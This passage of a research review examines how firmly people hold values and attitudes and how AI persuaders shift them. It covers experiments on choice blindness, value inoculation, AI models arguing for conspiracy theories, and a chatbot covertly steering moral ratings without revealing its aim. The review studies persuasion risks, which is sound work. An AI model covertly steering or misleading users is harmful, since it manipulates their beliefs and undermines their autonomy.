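
Comparing people's opinions before and after an argument would miss this effect. Someone might rate a policy 7 out of 9 both times but be much more certain of that rating the second time. An AI system that argued well but failed to persuade them could leave them less open to the next argument, even a better one.

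People can become surer of an attitude without having better reasons for it. *Values and attitude certainty* (2022) describes an experiment in which 190 students read an editorial for abolishing civil rights policies that students at the university generally supported. The students wrote down their thoughts, and a computer then gave some of them a made-up score for how far those thoughts rested on their important values. Students given 9 out of 10 rated the clarity of their attitude at 6.36 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.57 for those given 2 and 5.59 for those given no score. The students given 9 were not significantly more confident that their attitude was correct, and the scores didn't change students' attitudes.

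The editorial itself probably lowered support for civil rights policies. In an earlier test, other students had rated such policies at an average of 6.97 out of 9, compared with 5.45 among those who read the editorial and received no feedback score. The comparison is rough because the two groups answered different questions, but it suggests that support had fallen before the feedback made some students feel clearer about where they stood. If people can feel clear about an opinion that someone has just changed, their certainty at the end of a conversation is a poor guide to whether they held that opinion at the start.

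In two further studies, students who felt clearer about their attitude also thought they had considered the editorial more carefully and resisted it more successfully. The researchers didn't check this self-reported resistance by attacking the attitude a second time.

Linking an opinion to values may strengthen it in a less superficial way. *Opening the mind before it closes*, a dissertation, found that considering a message in light of important values makes people think harder about it, and that the resulting attitudes are more resistant to change later. This happened even when people didn't regard those attitudes as expressing their core values. The protection may come from the extra thought. If so, a value that someone has never thought about might offer little protection.

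### Values as truisms

In *Values as truisms* (1998), Gregory Maio and James Olson proposed that values are like McGuire's cultural truisms. Most people learn early that equality or helpfulness is good, and because those around them agree, they never need to build arguments for it. If this theory is right, values could be more vulnerable than opinions on disputed policies, which people have had to defend.

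Political debate gives people little practice in defending their values, because they usually treat them as starting points. Maio (2002), in *Values*, gives the example of one person opposing abortion because it threatens the sanctity of life and another supporting it because it promotes freedom. Each may become skilled at applying a value to abortion without having to explain why that value matters.

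Maio and Olson tested the theory by asking people to analyse why they considered certain values important or unimportant. People who already have good reasons should be able to recall them and give the same rating as before, while people who have none must invent reasons on the spot and may then adjust their rating to fit. In the first experiment, analysing reasons changed people's ratings. In the second, it did so only when the researchers had not given people arguments for the values beforehand, which suggests that the ratings were unstable because people lacked arguments for them.

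In a third experiment, the effect appeared across people with a range of personalities. Ratings given after the analysis predicted related attitudes less well, but only among high self-monitors, people who adapt their behaviour closely to the social situation.

*Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022), a review of experiments on value change, reports that thinking about reasons raised the importance people gave to self-transcendence values, the broad group that combines benevolence and universalism. People may be unprepared to defend these values and still endorse them more strongly after thinking about them. The experiments show that the ratings can change, but only an attack on the values would test whether an opponent could lower them.

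Blankenship and colleagues carried out such attacks in 2012. In an experiment with 148 American students, half read a message against equality and half read one against affirmative action, a policy that many people support because they value equality. Students who read the attack on equality became less favourable towards it and less confident in their view of it. Hanel and colleagues report that attacking equality also changed attitudes to affirmative action more than attacking the policy directly did. People may anticipate a direct attack on a political opinion and prepare to resist it, but have no defences ready for the value behind it.

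This counts against the expectation that a general value is a more stable alignment target than the opinions based on it. At least for equality, a persuader might find the value easier to change than the opinions, and the opinions would then change too.

A separate experiment with 57 students suggests that confidence in a value can change before the value does. Some students recalled an experience that had made them doubt the value of freedom, and others recalled one that had made them confident in it. Russo and colleagues report that this affected how confident students were in freedom but not how favourably they rated it, so a survey that measured only importance would have missed the difference.

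### Inoculating a value

If values are vulnerable because people lack arguments for them, supplying those arguments should help. McGuire compared this to vaccination, in which exposure to a weakened virus prepares the body for a stronger one. Bernard, Maio and Olson applied his idea to the value of equality in *The vulnerability of values to attack* (2003).

Their first experiment involved 75 students in the United Kingdom. One group prepared by writing arguments for equality, another prepared by working through arguments against it, and a third did no preparation. All the students then read an essay attacking equality. Afterwards, the prepared students rated equality as more important than the unprepared students did, by 0.57 standard deviations. This means the average prepared student rated equality higher than about 72 per cent of the unprepared students.

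The second experiment, with 70 students, compared writing with reading. In the passive version of the defence, participants only read a total of 20 reasons for and against the importance of equality. Both reading and writing helped, and students who did both were the most resistant. In both experiments, prepared students argued more against the hostile essay, and this statistically accounted for the higher importance they gave equality afterwards.

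With so few students, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. If the three groups in the first experiment were equal, each had 25 students, and a difference of 0.57 between two groups of that size is compatible with a true effect from about zero to 1.1. The students also faced only one essay, on one value. Having 20 reasons in mind may prepare people well for an essay, whose arguments are fixed, but less well for an opponent who can reply to each reason.

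The results are consistent with Maio and Olson's if order matters. When people first think about their reasons for holding a value, their rating of it may shift, but the thinking also prepares them for a later attack on it. A value that someone has already examined should then be safer to record than one she has never questioned, even if she rates both the same.

### Values that people call absolute

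Psychologists call values that people say they would never trade for anything else protected values. For example, someone might say that no benefit could justify destroying an ancient forest. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that people often gave up the claim that a value was absolute once they considered counterexamples.

Suppose someone says she would protect the forest no matter what, but then agrees that one tree could be felled to let an ambulance through. The counterexample has corrected an overstatement, and she may care about the forest as much as ever. A developer who had recorded her first answer as a strict prohibition would have misunderstood her, but recording that she values the forest very highly would have been right both before and after she considered the ambulance.

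Baron and Leshner's finding is therefore stronger evidence against taking "never" literally than against the value itself. It also means that the most strongly worded answers on a questionnaire aren't necessarily the most resistant to persuasion. A persuader needs only one good counterexample to get someone to drop the word "never", and might then build on that concession to win larger ones.

### Choice blindness

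Other researchers have changed people's moral answers without giving them any argument. In choice-blindness experiments, they secretly alter people's answers and ask them to explain the altered answers. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this on 160 people walking in a park in Sweden. About half rated their agreement with general moral principles, and the rest with statements about current issues such as government surveillance of email, on a scale from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree").

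The questionnaire was attached to a clipboard, and some of its statements were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the first page over the back of the board, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off, revealing reversed versions of the same statements. A participant who had written 8 beside a statement that surveillance should be forbidden would turn back and find the 8 beside a statement that it should be permitted. The researchers would then ask the participant to read the reversed statement aloud and explain their view.

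Each participant discussed three answers, two of which had been reversed. Participants corrected a little under half of the reversals, usually by saying that they must have misread the question, and 69 per cent missed at least one. Many then defended the reversed position. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of what participants had said. For 53 per cent of participants, all three raters agreed that at least one explanation supported the opposite of the person's original view.

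Some of the missed reversals involved strong opinions. On average, the reversals that people missed had moved their answers by 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. People with more extreme answers were more likely to notice, but they still missed 31 per cent of reversals when their original answer was 1 or 9. Extreme answers may have been easier to catch only because reversing them moved them further, from 9 to 1 instead of from 6 to 4.

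People who said they held strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. This is weaker evidence against moral conviction than it seems, because Hall and colleagues asked about the strength of people's moral opinions in general, and someone with strong moral opinions may have no strong view on email surveillance. Luttrell's work measures how far one particular attitude rests on moral beliefs.

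Hall and colleagues consider whether people who miss a reversal had no real attitude, much as Converse concluded about people who gave inconsistent survey answers. They are reluctant to accept this, because the issues were among the most prominent in Swedish public debate, and it would mean that about half the population had no settled view on them. Another explanation is that people trusted the answers on the page more than their memory and tried to make sense of them. If so, they might have returned to their original view as soon as they answered again.

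Later experiments suggest that the effect can outlast the interview. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments, the first with 140 people. The researchers concluded that political attitudes can change lastingly when people hold false beliefs about their earlier answers and make up reasons for the answers they think they gave. An assistant that misremembered a user's values and asked her to elaborate on them might have a similar effect, even if no one intended it.

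Evidence on voting is mixed. During a Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers on issues dividing the left-wing and right-wing coalitions to match the opposing side. People detected at most 22 per cent of the alterations, and some changed their voting intentions. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, used the method in Argentina, and voting intentions did not change. In the United States, *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made both Democrats and Republicans see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least temporarily.

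The Argentine study's findings on certainty are also more encouraging. Confidence and level of agreement together separated the answers that were easy to manipulate from those that were very hard to manipulate. People who failed to notice an altered answer still reported less confidence in it than in their unaltered answers. A drop in certainty might therefore help flag a recorded value that isn't the person's own. It would miss some cases, because resisting an attack can raise certainty and a computer's flattering feedback can make people feel clearer.

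### Deliberate attempts to change values

Most of the experiments so far tried to change attitudes to particular issues or attacked a single value. Russo and colleagues reviewed 25 experiments, published between 1998 and 2019, that tried to change how important people considered values in Schwartz's scheme. These include experiments by Maio and Olson, Bernard and colleagues, and Blankenship and colleagues. The experimenters used widely varying methods and generally succeeded, with mostly small to medium effects.

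| What participants did | Participants | Change, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at ten pictures of Western or Chinese culture | 179 students | Personal values up 0.40 after Western pictures; social values up 0.43 after Chinese ones |
| Watched scenes from the film *Into the Wild* | 154 adolescents | Universalism up 0.40; conservation down 0.53 |
| Spent 30 minutes reading and writing about helping others | 36 students | Self-transcendence up 0.53 |
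| Did the same exercise and answered four weeks later | 58 students | Self-transcendence up 0.43 |
| Lived in a sealed habitat for 180 days | 4 adults | Benevolence up 2.08; universalism down 1.82 |

In the exercise about helping others, students read evidence that people are more helpful than most of us realise, ticked off helpful things they had done, described one of them, and wrote an essay to persuade others that benevolence matters. Much of this could happen in an ordinary conversation with a friendly chatbot, though the students knew they were taking part in a study.

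In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues showed 175 students an invented ranking of values, supposedly the average of their peers' answers. The students compared it with their own ranking, read a short essay in favour of the top values and wrote about why their peers might prize them. They came to rate those values higher and opposing values lower, as Schwartz's circle predicts. The method included social pressure, and an AI system could apply the same kind of pressure by telling users what most people believe.

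Some of the other methods gave people no reason to change their priorities. For instance, two research teams asked participants to think about their own death, which made some of them rate benevolence or universalism higher. A rise like this is hard to see as a considered change of values. Russo and colleagues distinguish temporary changes, in which something brings a value to mind just before people rate it, from long-term changes, in which people come to think differently. Researchers can't tell the two apart from a questionnaire completed minutes later.

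Very few experimenters measured people's values again later. The exercise about helping others still had an effect after four weeks. In a Japanese experiment, people imagined how they would feel if they achieved each of their values, and their ratings of those values rose immediately afterwards. Three months later, the increase had lasted for only three values: protecting the environment, social justice and social order. Russo and colleagues suggest that Japanese institutions may have been promoting justice and social order at the time, which would have reinforced the effect of the exercise.

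The published experiments also succeed suspiciously often. The 30-minute exercise, with 36 students, had a statistical power of 0.69, meaning an experiment of that size would detect an effect as large as the one observed 69 per cent of the time. If ten experiments each had that power, all ten would succeed only about 2 per cent of the time. Yet Russo and colleagues report that every kind of task produced a significant effect. They searched only for peer-reviewed articles and acknowledge that failed experiments often go unpublished. The true effects are probably smaller than the published ones, and some may not exist.

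### Values that nobody has attacked

Twenty of the 25 experiments targeted self-transcendence values, alone or alongside others. Only one of those 20 also targeted conservation values, such as security and tradition, although four of the other five experiments looked for changes across all values. Experimenters tended to push participants towards values the participants already approved of, such as helping others. Persuading students that kindness matters a little more than they had said may be much easier than persuading them that it matters less.

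Far fewer experiments tried to weaken a value, and these focused on equality, apart from the one that raised doubts about freedom. This leaves the resistance of honesty, loyalty, family security and most other values untested. A short essay weakened support for equality, though less so among people who had rehearsed arguments about it. Equality is also politically contested. Honesty might prove more resistant because few people have a motive to reject it, or less resistant because even fewer have had to defend it.

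To rank values by how well they resist persuasion, researchers would have to attack several of them with equally strong arguments, and none of these experiments did that. If an essay against equality has more effect than an essay against freedom, the first essay may simply be better written. Researchers would also need to follow people long enough to see which changes last, and to recruit beyond undergraduates. Undergraduates made up most of the samples in the review, and their values may be less settled than those of older adults.

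Even the experiments on equality leave some doubt about what changed, because Bernard et al. and Blankenship et al. each measured the value with a single question. People mean different things by equality. A student who lowers her rating after reading an essay attacking equality may care less about it, or she may value equal rights as much as before but now take the word to mean equal incomes.

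## Experiments with AI persuaders on political opinions and beliefs

Most of the experiments described so far used a fixed essay, whereas an AI system can answer each objection as it comes up. Researchers have therefore begun to test overt persuasion, in which an AI openly argues for one side of an issue in conversation. Nearly all of this work concerns policies or factual beliefs, not values, but it gives an idea of how much pressure an elicited answer might have to withstand.

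### AI against expert human persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the first three dealt with ten British policy questions. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Their partner was either a person or an AI model (Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 or Gemini 2.5 Pro), and they weren't told which. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic.

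| Persuader | Preparation | Shift beyond the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the issues a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours | 9.7 points |
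| AI | An instruction to lead with information | About 13 points |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the positions they expected to argue best and competed for a top prize of £1,000. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and looked up what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about 1 point, which could be due to chance.

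The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with 37 for the unrestricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how much people's opinions changed.

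This is good evidence that the AI's advantage comes from saying more in the same time. It is weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people, because the restriction changed several things at once. For example, someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply also has more time to think of objections.

Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. When more of the claims were wrong, people were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

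This kind of advantage may be smaller for values than for policies. Facts about rents might turn someone against rent control, but it is less obvious which facts would make them care less about fairness.

Earlier studies found AI less persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that spoken conversations with GPT-4o had 65 per cent of the effect of conversations with a person. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found that AI messages moved political attitudes by only 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and that interactive conversations were no more persuasive than a single generic message.

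Newer models probably explain part of the difference, and their instructions may too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that conditions that put more information into a conversation also made the AI more persuasive. GPT-4.5 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were most persuasive when told to rely on facts and evidence. Giving the model information about the user beforehand added only 0.43 percentage points, perhaps because an AI can respond to the reasons a person gives during the conversation anyway.

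Most of the effect in the British experiments faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 people from the policy experiments rated the same positions again. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. A yearly survey might therefore record only about a seventh of the shift from a single conversation with an AI. Users may talk to an assistant every day, though, and the experiments don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

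The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser about Save the Children, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could no longer detect either effect.

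### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

People might be better at resisting an AI when it argues for something false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their confidence again. Fact-checking classified about nine in ten of the theories as false.

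| Model | Change after arguments for the theory | Change after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The models raised belief roughly as much as they lowered it, unless the researchers had told them to be accurate. Very large changes were more often towards disbelief. With the unguarded GPT-4o, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points away from the theory after arguments against it, while 7 per cent moved that far towards it after arguments for it.

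The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, which usually argued against the theory even when they had told it to argue in favour, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The other models' safeguards did little to stop them from arguing for it.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories but barely changed how well it debunked them. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When it did argue in favour, it kept 64 per cent of the standard model's effect. A persuader can mislead with true statements by picking suggestive ones and leaving out context. When promoting theories, Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims about half as often as Gemini 3 Pro (41 per cent against 89 per cent) but raised belief more.

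An accuracy rule would protect a record of values less well than a record of factual beliefs. A fact-checker can test whether a plane's trail contains chemicals, but cannot check an AI's claim that security matters more than freedom.

Participants who had heard the case for a theory then talked to a second AI, also GPT-4o, which rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant began at 49 on the theory that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour, rose to 99 after the first conversation and dropped to 10 after the correction. Reassuringly, corrections can undo the damage, at least when they come straight away. But a developer who asked this person about the theory at all three points would have recorded three very different beliefs, and the final answer would have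 depended on which AI the person had talked to last.

The effects on what people would say publicly differed from the effects on their private beliefs. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced the proportion who would share a post supporting it by 24 percentage points. Arguments in favour raised that proportion by at most 9 points, depending on the model, even though most of the models had changed private belief substantially. Inferring people's beliefs from their posts would therefore have missed much of the change.

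### Why uncertain people reveal little about strong beliefs

Costello and colleagues accepted only people whose first rating fell between 25 and 75 and whose written description of their view showed real ambivalence. Their beliefs were therefore weak by design on at least three dimensions (certainty, ambivalence and extremity). This made sense for comparing the two directions of persuasion, because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in many other ways. But it left the experiments with no strongly held beliefs to compare with the weak ones. The researchers list studying believers and sceptics as a next step.

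The narrow range also makes the effects look larger in standard deviations. The 13.6-point rise in the first experiment equals 1.19 standard deviations, which implies that starting beliefs had a standard deviation of only about 11 points. In a sample that included firm believers and firm sceptics, the standard deviation might be nearer 30 points, and the same rise would equal about 0.45 standard deviations.

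In the earlier *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo argued with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory, and their belief fell by about 20 per cent. Belief fell by a similar amount, 22 per cent, among the uncertain people who heard the unguarded GPT-4o argue against their theory. The samples and models differ, so this comparison is rough, but believing a theory clearly didn't make people immune to arguments against it. The believers may have been unusually easy to persuade, since few of them can have met anyone with a detailed rebuttal of their particular theory.

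### Tests that compare strong and weak opinions

To test whether strong opinions resist AI persuasion better than weak ones, researchers need to argue against both in the same experiment. A set of experiments published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2024 did this with GPT-3, now a very old model. Each participant described a political issue that mattered deeply to them, and GPT-3 wrote arguments for and against their position. The answers covered 66 topics. Abortion, health care, gun control, immigration and climate change together made up just under half of the answers, so assigning everyone the same issue would have missed most people's strongest opinions.

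In one of these experiments, participants read arguments about their core issue and a more peripheral one. Some read only arguments supporting their position, some read only opposing arguments, and some read both. On core issues, the researchers detected no significant difference between the groups in how strongly people supported their position. The results for peripheral issues were mixed. Among participants encouraged to be accurate, reading both kinds of argument reduced support by 0.38 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with reading only supporting arguments. Reading only opposing arguments reduced it by 0.22 points, which could be chance (*p* = 0.10).

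People also defended their core issues more actively. When they wrote down their thoughts, hostile arguments raised the share of dismissive comments by 12 percentage points on core issues and 5 points on peripheral ones. But their certainty still shifted on core issues, though generally less than on peripheral ones. Some people may therefore have kept their position while becoming less sure of it.

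This is the most direct evidence that strong political opinions resist AI arguments better than weak ones, but the AI was a weak persuader because GPT-3 wrote single-sentence arguments and could not reply. In another of the experiments, longer and more emotional arguments shifted people's positions on core issues by about half a point on the seven-point scale, so those positions were not fixed. Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with an AI that delivers 37 claims in 14 minutes and answers objections, which would be a much harder test.

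Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) used a format closer to a real conversation in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person for about ten minutes on one of 30 topics, such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In some debates the opponent knew the participant's age, gender, politics and other personal details. The researchers sorted the topics into low, medium and high strength, based on the average strength of opinion in earlier ratings by a separate group of 60 people.

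When given participants' personal details, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81 per cent compared with a human opponent. The advantage was statistically significant for topics of low and medium opinion strength but not for those of high strength, where the estimate was 64 per cent (*p* = 0.14). The experiment had too few debates on each kind of topic to show whether strong opinions held firm. The confidence interval for high-strength topics ran from −15 to +216 per cent, which includes both no advantage and an advantage much larger than the overall one.

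Two features of the design would limit the result even with more participants. Salvi and colleagues measured opinion strength by topic, so someone indifferent to a divisive issue counted as having a strong opinion on it. They also assigned sides at random, so a committed opponent of abortion might have had to defend it, and a persuasive GPT-4 would then have moved her back towards her own view. The finding about personal details is also less secure. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues fixed a calculation error and reported that GPT-4 with these details was not significantly more persuasive than GPT-4 without them.

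Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 characteristics of the people in their experiments and found that two affected the AI's advantage over human persuaders. One was how far people already agreed with the position. The advantage was 8.7 points for people at the 25th percentile of agreement and 3.7 points for those at the 75th. Some of this difference may arise because the scale ends at 100, so someone who starts at 85 can rise by only 15 points. It is therefore unclear whether the AI did especially well against people who disagreed. Agreement also does not measure how firmly someone holds a view.

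The other characteristic was knowledge of the issue. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 points among those who knew less. Informed people may resist a large number of facts a little better because more of them are familiar. The difference is modest, and these figures don't show how far the AI moved each group in total.

Few studies test whether certainty, importance or moral conviction predicts resistance to AI persuasion. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a study of moral dilemmas, people with less confidence in their judgement were more likely to accept the AI's counterarguments. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025), 266 people gave their opinion on a controversial topic and their confidence in it before and after a debate with GPT-4o or a session with a fixed opposing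 statement. This design could show whether confident people change their opinions less, but the main analysis compared the groups without using confidence as a predictor.

In that study, opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points on a five-point scale after a debate with the standard chatbot and 0.75 points after the fixed statement. Given the spread of the answers, the true difference between the two could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5 points. The measure ignores direction, so a person who moved away from the chatbot's view counted the same as one who moved towards it.

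More often, researchers look at people's relationship with AI. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) specified in advance six characteristics that might affect persuasion, including trust in language models, political interest and breadth of news sources. None measured how strongly people held the opinion at stake. Trust made no detectable difference in that study. But in the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in either direction, and frequent users of AI moved less. Political identity and religiosity had no reliable effect in those experiments.

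People differ a great deal in how far AI persuasion moves them. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. They used a clustering method to sort 84 of these records into two groups. The 44 people in one group hardly moved, while the 40 in the other shifted a lot early in the conversation and then drifted part of the way back. Clustering will divide people into two groups even if they differ only by degrees, so there may not be two types of person. Still, an average shift would describe hardly anyone in this sample well. If the researchers had also measured at the start how certain people were and how important the issue was to them, they could have checked whether those who hardly moved were the ones with strong opinions.

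*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) found similar resistance, with people's convictions changing slowly even after repeated conversations with AI. Part of this could be ordinary stability, since panel surveys also find that people's views are stable when nobody is trying to change them.

### Arguing back

Strong opinions may resist persuasion partly because people argue back, as the dismissive comments on core issues and the earlier experiments on equality suggest. If people argue less with an AI than with a person, their strong opinions could be less resistant to AI persuasion.

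Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments with Jung in which participants discussed a matter of taste, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was another participant. In both cases, a language model generated replies intended to change the participant's mind. People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however", gave fewer reasons for their own view, and were persuaded more.

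Participants apparently saw little point in arguing with an AI because they considered its position fixed. Many said that AI couldn't hold a real opinion, or that its opinion was hard-coded. When the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, or gave them the goal of persuading their partner, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. The advantage disappeared when participants received a one-way message, as this explanation predicts, because nobody in either group could argue back.

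Someone who tells a friend that evening runs are a bad idea may have to give reasons when the friend disagrees, and convince herself a little more by giving them. If an assistant disagrees, she may just read its reply. Tomaino argues that she is then more open to the opposing view because she hasn't strengthened her own.

Other experiments cast doubt on how general this is. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with a language model, and labeling it an AI or a human expert did not significantly change how far their belief fell. This may differ from Tomaino's result because of the word "expert", since people may be as reluctant to argue with a specialist as with a machine. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports no clear evidence that the label changed how much people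 argued (*p* = 0.06), and people found the AI label more threatening to their freedom and less neutral than the human one.

The effect also can't explain all of AI's advantage in the British experiments, where participants didn't know what kind of partner they had. We can only guess whether it applies to strong opinions, because the topic was morning exercise, which few people feel strongly about. Someone who regards abortion as murder might argue with a chatbot that disagreed, even if she thought its position was fixed. Researchers could test this by first measuring participants' moral conviction and certainty, then telling half of them that they were facing an AI, and counting the arguments each person made in reply.

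Willingness to think hard may matter more than knowledge. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how people responded to an AI's counterarguments in physics, logic and probability. Expertise in the field didn't help people resist, but those with a greater need for cognition (a tendency to enjoy effortful thinking) were less persuaded, by 3.9 percentage points per standard deviation. In the study of slow-changing convictions, however, people with a greater need for cognition were more susceptible. Both findings could be right if such people examine arguments more closely, which would make them less likely to accept bad arguments and more likely to accept good ones.

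In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, warning people that ChatGPT was politically biased made it less persuasive, but also lowered their trust in AI chatbots generally. A developer who wanted to elicit values through conversation might do better to tell users that the assistant can change its position and invite them to persuade it. This would encourage users to state their reasons, but it could also make their views firmer than they were before the conversation.

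## Experiments with AI conversations on moral judgements and value priorities

Three experiments from 2026 are more directly about people's values than the research on policies and conspiracy theories. In two of them, an AI argued about right and wrong, and the effect on people's moral judgements was still present two weeks later. In the third, an AI instructed not to advocate anything changed which values people put first, but the change disappeared within minutes.

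### Pushing moral ratings up or down

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 young adults in Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly or a teacher hitting a sleepy student's hand with a ruler. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 ("not immoral at all") to 9 ("extremely immoral"), and how much punishment it deserved. After rating each act, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes, then rated the act again. The chatbot discussed four of the acts with the participant, and for the other four it discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

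When the chatbot discussed an act, its instructions depended on the participant's first rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it, for example by mentioning the pressures on the wrongdoer or ways to undo the harm. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it by mentioning foreseeable harm or the duties of the person's role. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. Its instructions were to rely mainly on questions and never to reveal which way it was pushing.

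| What the chatbot did | People | First rating | After the chat | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatted about a neutral topic | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The table covers the 47 people who answered again after two weeks. Only 26 of them had given a rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness.

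Views on punishment changed less consistently. Punishment ratings moved slightly in the chatbot's direction immediately after the conversations, but two weeks later there was no longer an overall difference from the neutral chats. When Teng and colleagues analysed arguments for strictness and leniency separately, the only significant change appeared at the follow-up, when people who had heard arguments for strictness wanted more punishment (4.25, up from 3.23). The chatbot's instructions concerned immorality rather than punishment, which may explain the less consistent results. A person can also decide that nepotism is less wrong than she thought and still want the manager disciplined. A developer could therefore reach different conclusions about how far a conversation had changed her views, depending on which question they asked.

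Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally likable and convincing. The researchers infer from this that people didn't notice the attempt to influence them. This is weak evidence, because someone can notice a chatbot steering them and still like it. The researchers didn't ask participants directly whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

The title also claims more than the experiment tested. A rating of a manager's nepotism measures an attitude to one act. Someone who came to excuse the manager may value fairness as much as before but think the relative deserved another chance.

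### How much of the shift was drift

The chatbot always pushed people in the direction their ratings were likely to move anyway. As in the panel surveys, people who give unusually high or low ratings tend to give more average ones the next time, an effect called regression to the mean.

Moral ratings can change without any persuasion. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people, mostly in Britain, to judge the same six dilemmas twice, about a week apart, without trying to change their minds. Each dilemma involved sacrificing one person to save five. Between the two sessions, 49 per cent of ratings changed and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.66.

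The neutral chats in Hong Kong were meant to reveal any such drift, but their average stays flat if people who started high drift down and people who started low drift up. The researchers' main measure of persuasion has a similar problem. It divides the change in a rating by the first rating, and counts movement in the chatbot's intended direction as positive. If the chatbot had argued for the change, a fall from 8 to 7 would count as 0.13 and a rise from 3 to 4 as 0.33. After neutral chats, the same changes would count as −0.13 and 0.33, so they would partly cancel out.

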